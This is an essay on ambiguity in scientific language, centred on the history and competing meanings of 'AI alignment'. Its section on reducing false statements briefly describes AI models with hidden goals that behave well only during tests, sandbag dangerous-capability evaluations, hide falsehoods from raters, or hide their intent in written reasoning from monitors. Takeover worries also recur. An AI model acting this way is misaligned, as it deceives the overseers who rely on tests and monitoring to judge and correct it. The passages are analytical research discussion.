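Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that signals can end up ambiguous even when precise ones are no harder to send, because the sender and receiver may want different actions. O'Connor illustrates this with a man who would rather hide his age from his partner. When asked, he says "well, I'm not 25 anymore", which may make him seem younger than he is.

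Suppose a developer knows how safe its system is on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. It wants the regulator to act as if the system were 0.1 safer than it is, whereas she wants to act on the truth. She can't trust an exact score, because the developer would have a reason to inflate it. But she can learn something if the developer uses only two words, "poor" for scores below 0.3 and "good" for scores above it. She then acts as if the score were in the middle of the range, at 0.15 for "poor" and 0.65 for "good".

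The developer now has no reason to use the wrong word. At a score of exactly 0.3, it wants her to act on 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65. Below that score it prefers the 0.15 she acts on when it says "poor", and above that score it prefers the 0.65 she acts on when it says "good". The loose word sometimes helps the developer. At a score of 0.6, for example, she acts on 0.65, which is closer than the true score to the 0.7 it wants.

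The two sides can't sustain a third word if what they want differs by 0.1, and a much larger gap would leave them with none. Santana notes that when people have too little common interest, their signals become meaningless because the receiver can't trust the sender. A more detailed scale would not help the regulator unless somebody could check the developer's answers.

Eric Eisenberg, who studied communication in organisations, gave an influential account of strategic ambiguity in 1984. He wrote that "the more ambiguous the message, the greater the room for projection", meaning that listeners fill in the gaps to fit what they already believe. A director might announce that her company will develop AI "responsibly". One employee expects slower releases and another expects better privacy rules, and both support the plan.

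People can use ambiguity either to rally a diverse coalition or to manipulate, according to the encyclopedia OECS, which cites Eisenberg. The director's sentence could do either. She may mean to do both things and have only postponed the details, or she may mean to do neither and have won the employees' support under false pretences. Eisenberg thought the ethics of such a strategy depend on the goals and values of the people involved, so we can't tell from the wording alone which she is doing.

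People can also use a double meaning openly. Making Science Public's *Polysemy, power and ethics in AI discourse* (2026) gives the example of someone who says "I have cold feet" and is jokingly offered socks. The post argues that such play can strengthen social bonds. It works because both people see both meanings, which they fail to do in a hidden disagreement.

### Stretching a theory and narrowing it afterwards

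In *Strategic Ambiguity in the Social Sciences*, Frankenhuis, Panchanathan and Smaldino (2023) use "strategic ambiguity" more narrowly, to mean ambiguity that serves self-interested goals. They argue that there are two ways it can make the evidence for a scientific theory look stronger than it is, whether or not the scientist intends this.

Theory stretching means reading an ambiguous claim more broadly to cover results outside its original scope. Suppose a researcher predicts that a training method will make a language model "better aligned", and her paper implies that the model will follow instructions more closely. The trained model doesn't do that, but it refuses more dangerous requests. She writes that refusing such requests is part of alignment and reports that the results support her theory.

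Post-hoc precision means reading the claim more narrowly so that it seems to match the results exactly. Suppose the researcher's prediction covered following instructions, refusing dangerous requests and telling the truth, but only truthfulness improved. If she then presents her theory as a theory of truthfulness and doesn't say that she has dropped the rest, readers will see a successful prediction without knowing that two others failed.

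Even a method that does nothing will sometimes seem to work under these rules. If each of three independent tests has a 5 per cent chance of a false positive, and the researcher accepts success on any of them, she has about a 14 per cent chance of finding support for the method.

Frankenhuis and colleagues accept that scientists may openly broaden or narrow a theory, because learning involves changing one's beliefs to fit the evidence. The problem is crediting the old claim with evidence that supports only the new one. Researchers can guard against this by stating before the study which results would count for or against the theory.

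Frankenhuis and colleagues give a real example from 2016, the hypothesis that groups "will produce better results" if their members remain distinct individuals. The paper that proposed it discussed relay teams, families, corporations and governments, but didn't say which groups the hypothesis covered or what "better" meant. The term "organizational effectiveness" has a similar problem. Frankenhuis and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis can suggest useful research but that nobody can test it directly.

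They don't want scientists to define everything at once, because when nobody understands a subject well, people who read a loose claim differently may investigate more possibilities between them. But they also distinguish broad questions from ambiguous ones. In the game of 20 Questions, "Is it a human?" rules out many answers, and both players know what it means. Johannsen's original "gene" was broad in much the same way.

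### How honest researchers can end up with unclear theories

Frankenhuis and colleagues argue that unclear theories can spread even if every scientist acts in good faith. Suppose two researchers are equally honest, but one has a precise theory that fails half its tests and the other has a loose theory that seems to pass all of them. The second has the more consistent record, which may help her publish and get a better job. She then trains more students, who learn to write theories as she does. Nobody has to prefer vagueness for this to happen, and she may sincerely believe her theory has done well.

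Reviewers can make the problem worse. If applicants state in a grant proposal how many people they will study, reviewers can complain that the number is too small, while applicants who give no number may escape criticism. Smaldino calls this "RAPPing", short for "rewarding ambiguity and penalizing precision".

The paper ends with a small model of these incentives. A precise researcher gets useful results with probability p, earning 1 unit of credit, and otherwise earns nothing. An ambiguous researcher earns q on average, a number between 0 and 1, because her work is less valuable than a precise success but can accommodate any result. Precise work costs c_L and ambiguous work costs c_H, which is smaller. Precision pays only if

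p − c_L > q − c_H

Suppose precise work earns 0.5 in credit and costs 0.35, while ambiguous work earns 0.3 and costs 0.1. After costs, the precise researcher is left with 0.15 and the ambiguous one with 0.2. Frankenhuis and colleagues suggest that a research community could fix this by giving less credit to ambiguous work, and they warn against letting precise work cost much more than ambiguous work.

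The model explains why a researcher might choose ambiguity, but it doesn't simulate how the choice spreads from one generation to the next. It also assumes that ambiguous work takes less effort and is worse. That seems reasonable when the alternative is a theory in equations that took months to develop. It is less obvious in a new field, where a precise definition can be both easy to write and bad. For example, one could define an aligned model as one that scores above 90 per cent on a particular test. Frankenhuis and colleagues also don't know how common theory stretching and post-hoc precision are, and they propose surveys to find out.

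### Whether anyone discovers the misreading

When a receiver in a signalling game misreads a signal and chooses the wrong act, both players usually lose only that round's payoff and then play again. Feedback can also help people develop a shared code from nothing. *Exploiting individual differences to bootstrap communication* (2025) describes a simulation in which five agents had 12 signals for 36 meanings and at first could not communicate. Feedback resolved the ambiguity even when the situation gave the receiver no clue to the topic.

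Researchers often have to wait much longer for feedback, or never get any. Frankenhuis and colleagues mention a project that gave many teams of analysts the same data and research question. The teams' results varied. Even though the project was designed to compare their work, it took a later reanalysis to suggest that they had answered different versions of the question.

How long a misreading goes unnoticed can determine whether a definition is worth writing. Suppose a writer can define a term in one day. If he doesn't, there is a 10 per cent chance that a colleague will misread it and waste half a day a week until she notices. If she would notice after two weeks, the expected loss is a tenth of a day, so he is right to skip the definition. If she would take fifty weeks, the expected loss is two and a half days, so he should write it. The break-even point is twenty weeks with one such reader,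 but only two weeks with ten.

In every version of this example, the writer saves the day it would take to write a definition, and his readers bear the losses. In O'Connor's game, each signal lowers both players' payoffs, so they have the same reason to choose the right number of signals. A writer and his readers may all want the field to make progress, but he has little reason to write a definition if he never hears about the weeks they lost.

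The models' conclusions therefore differ mainly because their assumptions differ about whether people want the same outcome, whether they share enough context, how much effort precision takes, and how soon they discover a mistake. Conditions at the wartime Radiation Laboratory favoured loose terms in all four respects. In particular, its staff could find out whether a radar set worked by switching it on.

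A company's public claim that its model is "aligned" may be unfavourable in all four respects. The company gains if readers interpret the word generously, and those readers come from many backgrounds. The company could say what it tested in one sentence, with almost no effort, and a customer might not discover for years that she had misunderstood the claim.

These models are harder to apply to young research fields because they assume that a speaker can choose to be more precise and knows how much effort that would take. Priestley could not have chosen to draw the distinction he needed, because nobody had made it yet.

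## Counts of words and citations

Researchers who count words and citations can cover millions of papers, including those from fields that achieved little, which historians tend to overlook. But they can't ask each writer what she meant, so they infer it from the surrounding words and from who cited the paper later.

### Ambiguous abstracts and connected citations

In *Ambiguity and Engagement* (2018), the sociologists Peter McMahan and James Evans tested whether loose language brings researchers together. They proposed that the more ambiguous a publication is, the better integrated the later work that cites it will be, on average, and that ambiguity causes disagreement, which keeps scholars engaged with one another. According to Sterner, they used about two million article abstracts and bibliographies from the sciences, humanities and arts.

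They measured ambiguity by how often writers substituted synonyms for each other in the same grammatical context. Suppose some writers call a method "robust" in sentences where others would write "stable", "accurate" or "general". A reader who sees "robust" in such a sentence has several meanings to choose from. If other writers use only "stable" there, she has far fewer.

Articles with the same number of citations can differ in integration. Suppose two articles are each cited by twelve later papers. The papers that cite the first also cite one another, while those that cite the second fall into three groups of four, with no citations between groups. Only the first article has drawn its readers into a common discussion.

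McMahan and Evans found that more ambiguity went with more engagement. Sterner describes the effect as small but consistent and statistically significant. Significance means little in a sample this large. With two million independent observations, a correlation of 0.002 would pass the usual test while accounting for less than 0.001% of the variation. The real effect may be much larger, but we can't tell from its significance whether anyone working in a field would notice it.

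A small average effect could also come from large effects that nearly cancel out. Perhaps terms like "gene" unite a field and terms like "organizational effectiveness" divide it. Someone deciding whether to define "aligned" needs to know which kind of term it is, which the average doesn't show.

A paper's topic might explain both how ambiguous its wording is and how many citations it gets. A paper on a broad question probably uses more general words than a paper on one enzyme, and general words tend to have more meanings. Broad questions may also attract people who read and cite one another. If so, rewriting the enzyme paper in more ambiguous language would not bring it more citations.

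The dissertation *Microfoundations and measurement for ambiguity in communication with application to social networks* objects that research such as McMahan and Evans's treats ambiguity as "noise" or "optional", although it is common and comes in degrees. The objection to "optional" is most relevant to a young field, where writers may not have precise words to choose yet. They may also cite one another a lot because much is still unsettled.

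### Fruitful exchange or shared confusion

McMahan argues that imprecise language can make a community of scholars more cohesive and lead to "more engaged and fruitful scientific outcomes". Connected citations are reasonable evidence of engagement, but much weaker evidence that it was fruitful.

The quarrel over ENCODE would probably look like a success if measured by citations. Critics of the project cite it, its defenders cite the critics, and later commentators cite both. Some of this exchange was useful because it separated the senses of "function". But if ENCODE's researchers had separated them in 2012, biologists could have skipped part of the argument and would have had fewer reasons to cite one another.

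Papers may also cite each other when they only seem to agree. Suppose one team finds that larger image classifiers cope better with unfamiliar photographs, and another finds that they cope better with photographs altered to fool them. Both teams report that larger models are "more robust" and cite each other in support, and a review then cites both. Citations now link all three papers, but only one study supports each finding. Frankenhuis and colleagues warn that ambiguous claims can make support look stronger than it is, and a dense network of citations may make this worse by giving the impression that many people have checked the claim.

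To distinguish fruitful exchange from confusion, someone would have to read the sentences where papers cite each other and check whether both papers use the key term in the same sense. Reading a few hundred of these sentences would probably be more informative than counting words in another million abstracts.

Papers that share a term don't necessarily cite one another either. In 1973 the sociologist Mark Granovetter argued that weak ties, such as those between acquaintances, are more likely than strong ones to link separate communities, and so are crucial for carrying information between groups. Sterner describes a 2021 study in which Keuchenius and colleagues traced this idea, "the strength of weak ties", through later citations. They found three fairly distinct clusters of papers. One treated weak ties as a feature of organisations such as businesses, another as a feature of individuals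 in a social network, and the third as a feature of efficient networks in general, whether or not they consisted of people.

Granovetter's idea succeeded widely, and each cluster adapted it to its own projects. This may have done no harm, since a researcher studying businesses may not need results about networks in general. But the case shows that communities can adopt the same phrase and still work largely apart. The popularity of "alignment" among people who worry about takeover and people who worry about social harm is therefore not evidence that the two groups cooperate. Better evidence would be papers they wrote together, or results from one group that the other used correctly.

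### Words that outsiders don't know

A field can avoid loose words by coining precise ones, but outsiders may then be unable to read its papers. *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026) cites a count by Barnett and Doubleday, who found 1.1 million different acronyms in 24 million titles and 18 million abstracts published between 1950 and 2019. About 30 per cent of them appeared only once.

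*Words as Gatekeepers* (2022) reports a much broader study of specialised vocabulary, covering 12 million abstracts from 2000 to 2019 in 293 subfields. Its researchers scored each word by how strongly it is associated with a subfield, using a measure called normalised pointwise mutual information:

score = log[P(w, f) / (P(w) P(f))] / −log P(w, f)

Here P(w) is the probability that a word picked at random from the whole collection is w, P(f) is the probability that it comes from subfield f, and P(w, f) is the probability of both. The score is 1 if the word and the subfield always occur together, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if they never occur together.

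For example, suppose a subfield supplies one in 100 words in the collection, and a certain word makes up one in 1,000 of the subfield's words but only one in 10,000 of all words. The word is ten times as common in the subfield as overall, and P(w, f) is one in 100,000. With base-10 logarithms, the score is 1/5, or 0.2. The word "treebank", which means a collection of sentences marked up with their grammar, scored 0.401 for research on language processing by computer.

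Counting words misses common words that a subfield uses in a special sense. To find those, the researchers took about 4,400 widely used words and had a language model predict which other words could replace each one in a sentence. They treated each group of replacements that tended to appear together as a separate sense. For "bias", the most likely replacement was "skew" in statistics, "charge" in optoelectronics, "preference" in cognitive psychology and "error" in climatology. When they checked their scores against an online dictionary that labels words by field, the replacement method found more of the specialised words than counting words alone.

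Biologists stood out for using words that few other people use. Vilhena and colleagues had found in 2014 that specialised phrases separate the biological sciences more than the behavioural and social sciences. Mathematicians, physicists, economists and researchers in technology more often gave common words a special sense. A subfield's score for unusual words didn't predict its score for unusual senses, so the two measures can disagree about how hard a field is to read.

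Researchers in most fields, though not in physics or medicine, used less jargon of both kinds in abstracts for six general journals, including *Nature* and *Science*, than in abstracts for specialised journals. This suggests that writers adapt to mixed audiences, but it doesn't show what they wrote instead of the jargon. An immunologist might replace "Treg", the name of a type of immune cell, with a plain description or a loose word such as "self".

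The researchers then measured, separately for each of 19 broad fields, how many citations a paper received in the five years after publication and how widely those citations were spread across subfields. The measure of spread combined the share of subfields that cited the paper, how evenly the citations were divided among them, and how different those subfields were from one another. The researchers adjusted for the year, the number of authors, the length of the abstract, the number of references and the journal's usual citation rate. The table shows the number of fields in which each kind of jargon was associated with a higher or lower result.

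| Outcome and kind of jargon | Fields with a higher result | No clear difference | Fields with a lower result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of citations: specialised words | 6 | 4 | 9 |
| Number of citations: common words in special senses | 14 | 2 | 3 |
| Spread of citations: specialised words | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| Spread of citations: common words in special senses | 1 | 5 | 13 |

On the usual reading of the figures, computer science papers with an extra ten specialised words in every hundred received about 8 per cent fewer citations, while those with an extra ten common words used in special senses received about 7 per cent more. Both kinds of jargon were associated with a narrower spread of citations.

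"Aligned" is a common word with specialized meanings. If it follows the pattern of other such words in computer science, papers that use it may be cited more often but by a narrower range of subfields. That would be some evidence against the view that familiar words help connect disciplines. However, the study looked for meanings specific to particular subfields, so it would mostly miss a word that researchers in one subfield use in several ways.

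Martínez and Mammola reported in 2021 that papers with more specialised terminology receive fewer citations, but their study shows only a correlation. In *Jargon for Trouble*, Noichl offers two explanations. Specialised papers may interest fewer people, in which case plainer words would not help much. Or people may give up on a paper when they can't follow its title or abstract, and so never cite it. He thinks Martínez and Mammola favour the second explanation, but that the evidence doesn't yet show which is right. He also worries that philosophers who write about ancient or non-Western thought get high jargon scores because they can't avoid certain terms.

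Other studies point the opposite way for difficult writing in general. *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?* (2026) describes several in which less readable abstracts received more citations, including a study of 4.3 million articles. But standard readability scores depend mainly on the length of words and sentences. They rate short words such as "gene" and "self" as easy, so these studies provide very little evidence about words with several meanings.

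### Why jargon and looseness have different costs

Someone outside the field who reads "treebank" knows she doesn't understand it. She can look it up, ask a colleague or stop reading. If she stops, the writer loses a reader and perhaps a citation, and she may miss a useful result, but she hasn't learned anything false.

A researcher from another field who sees "bias" or "aligned" in a paper may think she understands the term, keep reading, and cite the paper for a claim it doesn't support. Her mistaken citation still adds to the paper's count and spreads its citations more widely across fields.

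Citation counts make jargon look more harmful than loose terms, because the harm from jargon lowers the count while some of the harm from loose terms raises it. A field that chose its vocabulary to maximise citations from other disciplines could end up with terms that outsiders find easy to use but also easy to misunderstand.

Replacing every loose word with a new precise one would solve the second problem but create the first. It is simpler to add an adjective, as biologists do when they write "evolutionary function" or "biochemical function". Outsiders recognise the noun and can see from the adjective that it has a particular sense here.

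### Whether writers drop loose terms as a field grows

Sterner calls pairs such as "function" and "evolutionary function" partial synonyms, because they share some possible meanings but not all. A biologist who means the evolutionary sense can use either term, as long as readers can tell from context what the short form means.

We can predict from Sterner's warning about growing communities that, other things being equal, writers will switch to longer terms with fewer meanings as a field grows or becomes more mixed and readers get less help from context. They should return to the short terms if the membership stabilises or the field puts more into training newcomers. For example, if biologists in a small field used plain "function" for 70 of every 100 mentions of the evolutionary sense, that number might fall to 40 after many chemists and computer scientists joined.

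The prediction assumes that writers want to convey one definite meaning. Sterner also predicts the opposite for strategic writers, who prefer the loose word when their audience is mixed. Loose terms could therefore become more or less common as a field becomes more mixed, and someone who looked only at the total could explain either result. Comparing different parts of the same paper would help. A writer who uses "alignment" in an introduction for a wide audience and "instruction following" in the methods section may be using the loose word to attract readers and the precise one to report her results.

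Sterner presents these as hypothetical scenarios and does not test them. To test them on alignment papers, someone would have to decide which terms can replace "alignment" in each of its senses, perhaps starting from the three competing ideals that Jha and colleagues distinguish. They would then read a sample of papers from each year and record which sense each writer intended. A computer could count "alignment" and "instruction following" in seconds, but a rise in the second term might only mean that more people had started working on instruction following.

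Fashion could also distort word counts. Sterner cites work showing that a topic's popularity can affect whether partial synonyms such as "airplane" and "aeroplane" compete or coexist. If funders begin to favour "alignment", writers may use it for work they previously called something else. The loose term would then become more common even if readers were no better at working out what it meant.

Writing software is a newer complication. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026) compares engineering abstracts with projections from earlier trends. After chat assistants appeared, the share of words with nine or more letters was 10.8 per cent higher than projected. A researcher who found longer words in recent alignment papers might conclude that writers were being more careful with a growing audience, when the longer words actually came from chat assistants.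 To rule this out, she could start with papers from before the assistants were available, or compare alignment with a field whose writers use the same software but whose membership has hardly changed.

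## The record of the word "alignment"

Several of the people who introduced the term "AI alignment" have described what they meant by it and how they found out that others meant something else, which is evidence that word counts can't provide.

### From "Friendly AI" to "alignment"

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of AI more capable than people, used to call its subject "Friendly AI". In 2001 it defined this as the study of how to ensure that AI systems able to plan in the real world benefit people and do not harm them. According to Rob Bensinger of MIRI, the definition was about what a system does, whatever method its designers use. But "friendly" suggested the whole problem was giving a machine good values, so MIRI wanted a more neutral word.

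By 2014 Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted a new name too. Bensinger recalls that Russell and MIRI both disliked "the control problem", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term, and that Russell suggested "alignment" in conversation. *When was the term AI alignment coined* dates the change using drafts of MIRI's research agenda, which used "Friendly AI" on 23 October 2014 and "aligned AI" by 20 November. Russell wrote about "the value alignment problem" in an essay that November. MIRI left out "value" because it didn't want people to think that teaching a machine human values was the whole problem.

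Russell may not have coined the term. He later told someone at an event that he had not, and Shapiro and Shachter had already written a paper about "value alignment" in 2002. *Resolved who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety* reports only 18 citations of that paper and leaves open whether it influenced Russell.

MIRI deliberately chose a word with little content, as Johannsen had with "gene", but Johannsen said what he was leaving open. By Bensinger's account, MIRI and Russell had understood "Friendly AI" in moderately different ways, and they carried the difference over to the new word without noticing. Russell's meaning covered giving AI good goals and having it defer to people. MIRI's also covered limiting what an AI can do, or keeping it in a secure computer ("boxing"). The difference became apparent gradually, after both had started using "alignment" in public.

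MIRI's own definition also changed. In December 2014 it called a smarter-than-human system aligned if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals". By July 2016 MIRI was using "aligned" as short for "aligned with the interests of the operators". An AI that served the interests of a dictator who operated it could meet the second definition but not the first.

Bensinger told readers to treat his history with caution, because his colleague Nate Soares had skimmed it and found it didn't quite match his own memories. The dated drafts are stronger evidence than anyone's memory of a conversation.

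### Christiano's narrower definition

Paul Christiano, another researcher worried about advanced AI, had been writing about "AI control". He switched to "AI alignment" in 2017, after an email discussion in which Bensinger suggested the term for what Bostrom called the second principal-agent problem. A principal-agent problem can arise when one party, the principal, delegates work to another, the agent, who has different aims or information. In Bostrom's second problem, the developers are the principal and the AI is the agent.

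Christiano concluded that an AI is aligned if it is trying to do what its principal wants. He later wrote that he had probably misunderstood what Bensinger intended.

In a definition published in April 2018, Christiano called an AI system A aligned with an operator H if "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". He compared such a system to a human assistant who is doing her best. If she books a flight to the wrong Birmingham, she has made a mistake but is still aligned with her employer. Learning more about the employer's plans would make her a better assistant without making her more aligned. Boxing, which means confining a system so that it can't do harm, doesn't count as alignment under this definition, because a system that would do harm if it got out isn't trying to help.

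This hidden disagreement about "alignment" is unusually well documented. Christiano thought it had done little damage, because he knew of almost no work MIRI cared about that fell outside his definition. Another researcher thought Christiano's narrower definition did some harm, because it moved problems such as helping people understand their own values, and protecting those values from manipulation by AI, from "alignment" to "competence", as if they mattered less. Even where everyone knew which definition applied, this researcher felt that using the word meant agreeing with Christiano's priorities. The definition clarified what Christiano meant, but people still disagreed about which problems were urgent.

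Christiano had a good argument against the broad meaning. If alignment research is whatever helps advanced AI produce good outcomes, then it includes AI ethics and even work on making AI more capable, as long as they help. He wrote that people who define the word so broadly cannot complain when others use it for anything at all. Bensinger replied that a narrow definition might lead researchers to neglect a useful technique because it didn't count as alignment. To distinguish the two meanings, both men have called Christiano's "intent alignment", which Bensinger contrasts with "outcome alignment".

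The adjective doesn't remove all the looseness. In inverse reinforcement learning, a machine infers what a person wants from what she does. If it starts from wrong assumptions about human behaviour, it may pursue something unrelated to her wishes. A critic of Christiano's definition asked whether such a machine is still trying to do what she wants. This is vagueness, because the critic and Christiano were discussing the same meaning but couldn't say exactly which cases it covered.

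### How the word reached language models

A newsletter on AI alignment started in April 2018, and the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion, followed in July. In November, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) addressed how to create agents that "behave in accordance with the user's intentions". This sounds like Christiano's definition but is about behaviour, so the assistant who books the wrong flight does not count as aligned under it. In December, Carroll (2018) found in *Overview of current AI Alignment Approaches* that the field had no single accepted definition, although Christiano's had become fairly popular.

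In 2022 OpenAI researchers described InstructGPT, a language model they had trained with human feedback to follow instructions. Jha and colleagues quote the paper's criticism that language models can produce untruthful, toxic or unhelpful text, and its conclusion that "these models are not aligned with their users". On this usage, a false answer is a failure of alignment even if it was the best answer the model could produce from what it had learned.

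The word had thus acquired a meaning that anyone with a chatbot could test, though people still used it for machines that did not exist yet. In a discussion of *AI alignment shouldn't be conflated with AI moral achievement*, a defender of the broad sense said he seemed to have lost the argument for keeping that sense. He had wanted AI companies to remember that their obligations go beyond making AI do what people want.

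Definitions based on intentions are also easy to adjust afterwards. Suppose a user asks a model to cut her company's costs and the model cancels the office insurance. She can call the model aligned because she intended savings if nothing goes wrong, but say that she never intended to be without insurance if the office burns down. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* recommends settling what the model has to match, whether an intention or something else, before seeing the consequences. It reports that recent definitions from OpenAI and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, count unauthorised or deceptive behaviour as misalignment even if it does no harm.

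### Three complaints

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *The Empty Signifier Problem*, compared "alignment" to what the political theorist Ernesto Laclau called an empty signifier, a term that rallies people with different aims because it has no fixed meaning. Groups gain power by giving it their own meaning. Hardly anyone objects to AI that is "aligned with human values", but the phrase doesn't specify which humans or which values.

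Kirk and colleagues point out that designers who collect data to train a model have to resolve the vagueness by deciding which qualities matter and who defines them. They can ask people about something broad, such as which answer is "better", or about specific qualities such as honesty. In either case, they can write a detailed definition that everyone must follow or let each person judge. One project asked people which summary of a text was best and gave them a long description of a good summary. Another asked visitors to a website which of two answers was better without explaining "better". Google researchers based their definition of "safety" on the company's own principles, whereas a team at Anthropic let the people testing its model decide what was harmful.

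These choices affect how a project interprets disagreement between raters. Suppose ten people read an answer about abortion and six call it harmful. A project with a fixed definition may treat the other four as mistaken and record the answer as harmful. A project designed to capture a range of opinion will keep the six-to-four split. If somebody combines the two datasets because both are "alignment data", minority views will count as errors in some records and as information in others.

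Kirk and colleagues show that projects with the same stated aim have made incompatible choices, but not that any model turned out worse as a result. The comparison with Laclau is an analogy, not a finding about who gained power. They ask only that researchers report the choice they made, and don't say which choice is best.

Also in 2023, *"AI Alignment" is a Dangerously Overloaded Term* proposed replacing the word with two others. "Aimability" would mean getting an AI to do what its creator, owner or user intends, whether good or bad, and "goalcraft" would mean working out which goals lead to the best outcomes. The post compares current usage to putting car engineers and satellite navigation designers in one field called "Gud Car Studies". It also suggests that, because the study of goals has no accepted name, researchers drift towards aimability, where they can improve a score and publish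 a paper.

The evidence for confusion here is some informal Twitter polls, in which respondents split fairly evenly between the two meanings. The polls don't show that the lack of a name kept anyone from studying goals, which may have attracted fewer researchers simply because they are harder to study.

The proposed split also rests on the disputed assumption that people can learn to aim an AI without knowing what they will aim it at. Peli Grietzer and Tushita Jha questioned this in a 2024 essay, arguing that a training method that makes some goals easy to specify may make others very hard. Anyone who shares their doubt would struggle to use "aimability" without conceding the point, much as chemists could not say "dephlogisticated air" without accepting phlogiston.

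Grietzer and Jha counted six problems that some people call "the alignment problem": avoiding takeover by AI agents, making AI's reasoning intelligible to people, making AI good at the tasks people specify, preserving human agency, getting advanced AI to learn what humans value, and securing good long-term outcomes for society. In their view, a person who speaks of a single alignment problem assumes that one of these matters most or that solving one would solve the rest.

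Grietzer and Jha traced one such assumption to a research group at Berkeley in the late 2010s. By their account, the group held that an advanced AI agent either has human values or wants to take over, so teaching it human values both prevents takeover and leads to a good future. The word "alignment" would then be enough for the whole field. Grietzer and Jha replied that people treat their friends well without fully knowing what those friends value, so perfect knowledge of human values may not be necessary. It may not be sufficient either, because a machine could understand our values and not care about them. A reader suspected that they had described the Berkeley view unfairly.

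Grietzer and Jha also described a dispute that the word "alignment" makes harder to resolve. Many mainstream AI researchers count making a model more reliable at its tasks as alignment work, while many researchers worried about takeover dismiss it as ordinary product development with a safety label. Grietzer and Jha wanted both sides to say how they think reliability bears on takeover, which looks like the main point of disagreement.

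One reader thought the problem was overstated. He wrote that a broad label can still be informative, and gave the example of "ethics", which covers everything from theories of moral truth to rules for allocating donated organs. Another reader could not think of a better term and preferred to add detail when needed.

### Two questions and three ideals

Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) start their argument from the grammar of the word. "Aligned" describes a relation between two things, so anyone who uses it has to say what should be aligned and what it should match. They argue that conceptions of alignment often differ on the first question as well as the second, as their three ideals do.

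| Ideal | What has to be aligned | What it has to match | The system is misaligned if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reliability | Behaviour that researchers can measure locally | The developers' intentions | Its outputs fall short of the most competent ones possible |
| Social judiciousness | AI as people use it in realistic settings | An outside moral or social standard | Its outputs create or worsen undesirable trends in society |
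| Takeover avoidance | What a highly capable future system optimises for | Targets that don't involve takeover | It optimises for undesirable effects in the real world |

The definitions are less precise than the labels. The third leaves out takeover, and it could cover a present-day recommender that maximises clicks by making people angry. Under the first, every real system is misaligned, because none is as competent as possible. Jha and colleagues also admit that the list is incomplete, and that people who worry about social harm don't always call their subject alignment. Some of the ambiguity may therefore come from applying the word to work that the researchers themselves described differently.

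Jha and colleagues attribute the conflicts between the ideals partly to differences in what people fear. People may fear incompetence, as when police use software that has learned biased associations from old arrest records, or competence in pursuit of the wrong goal. Fear of takeover is entirely of the second kind, because an incompetent machine won't take over. Social harm can come from either. A recommender may spread misinformation because it is bad at detecting it, or because somebody skilfully uses the system for propaganda.

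LaCroix offers a reason to keep one concept despite these differences. He treats alignment as a class of principal-agent problems, which arise when the system's objective is wrong, when people cannot see what the system is doing, or when the people it affects want different things. He would ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what must be given up to align it. Someone can use this framework without deciding which of the three ideals is the real one. But it adds a question to the two that Jha and colleagues ask, because a system can match its developers' intentions exactly and still fail the people it is used on.

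### Working through false statements

The main example in Jha and colleagues is the fix for hallucination, which counts as progress whether the concern is task reliability or misinformation.

Someone worried about takeover may oppose the change unless the developers add specific countermeasures. A model that makes fewer mistakes has a more accurate picture of the world, which may include facts about itself, such as that it is an AI and that people are testing it. If the model also has hidden goals, it could use this knowledge to behave well only during tests, or to deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging.

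Each step could fail, depending on how the developers reduce the falsehoods. Suppose a model answers 100 factual questions, 70 of them right and 30 wrong. One team connects it to a reference library, and it then gets 90 right and 10 wrong. Another team trains the original model to decline when it is unsure, and it then gets 65 right and 5 wrong and leaves 30 unanswered.

Both teams have reduced false statements, but which result is better depends on the ideal. For a user who wants answers, the library is clearly better, and the model that learned to decline may be worse than the original. For someone concerned with misinformation, both models are an improvement, and the one that declines is the best of the three. For someone concerned with takeover, the library is the more worrying change because it gives the model more knowledge, while learning to decline adds very little. So the claim that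 reducing falsehoods helps one ideal and harms another is too general, since it is plausible for the library but doubtful for the refusals.

A third team might penalise the model whenever a human rater catches a falsehood. The model could learn to tell the truth, or to limit its falsehoods to ones that raters miss. The second result would be bad under all three ideals, but a developer who measured reliability by the raters' scores would see it as progress.

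Jha and colleagues give some evidence of conflicts in practice. After OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, people noticed that both made false statements more often on one test than its earlier model GPT-4.5. Jha and colleagues use this to illustrate that training a model to do better at mathematics can leave it worse in ways the developers weren't checking. The models differed in many respects, so the comparison can't show that the mathematical training caused the falsehoods.

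Their other example is closer to the third team's problem. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers may train them to produce reasoning that doesn't look objectionable. Jha and colleagues cite a 2025 report in which OpenAI warns that this can lead a model "to hide its intent". The model would seem better behaved to users, but anyone monitoring it for bad intentions would have lost the best place to look for them. The conflict in this example doesn't depend on a long chain of assumptions about knowledge.

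### Whether the ideals mostly agree

One could object that such conflicts are rare. Most of what makes a model better by one standard might also make it better by the others, in which case the broad word would do little harm. Jha and colleagues call this objection more plausible than the claim that alignment has a single meaning, and they give some evidence for it. Besides filtering training data, they mention having outsiders test models before release. These testers can look for a model that works against human interests, a hidden flaw planted by a dishonest developer, or a product that isn't ready.

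They answer that even outside testing can go wrong if nobody states its purpose. A regulator worried about discrimination might receive a report on whether the model can copy itself to other computers, and one worried about takeover might receive a report on demographic bias. They add that anyone who thinks the ideals broadly complement each other has to argue for it, and that they have found no published argument for this view.

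The testing example is a good one, but it shows that an ambiguous word can leave a regulator with the wrong report. The two tests don't conflict, and she could have had both reports if she had asked for them. A few conflicts are enough to prove that the ideals sometimes compete, but not how often, which someone deciding whether to keep the word needs to know.

Jha and colleagues also reject the suggestion that the three camps differ only in their values. Almost nobody wants an AI takeover, so they infer that researchers who work on something else must find takeover implausible. That inference is too quick, because a researcher may think that takeover is quite possible but that she can do nothing useful about it, or that her training in sociology suits her better to another problem. But some prominent critics have called the danger overblown or nonsense, and their disagreement is about what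 will happen, which a definition of "alignment" won't settle.

### What the broad word may have made possible

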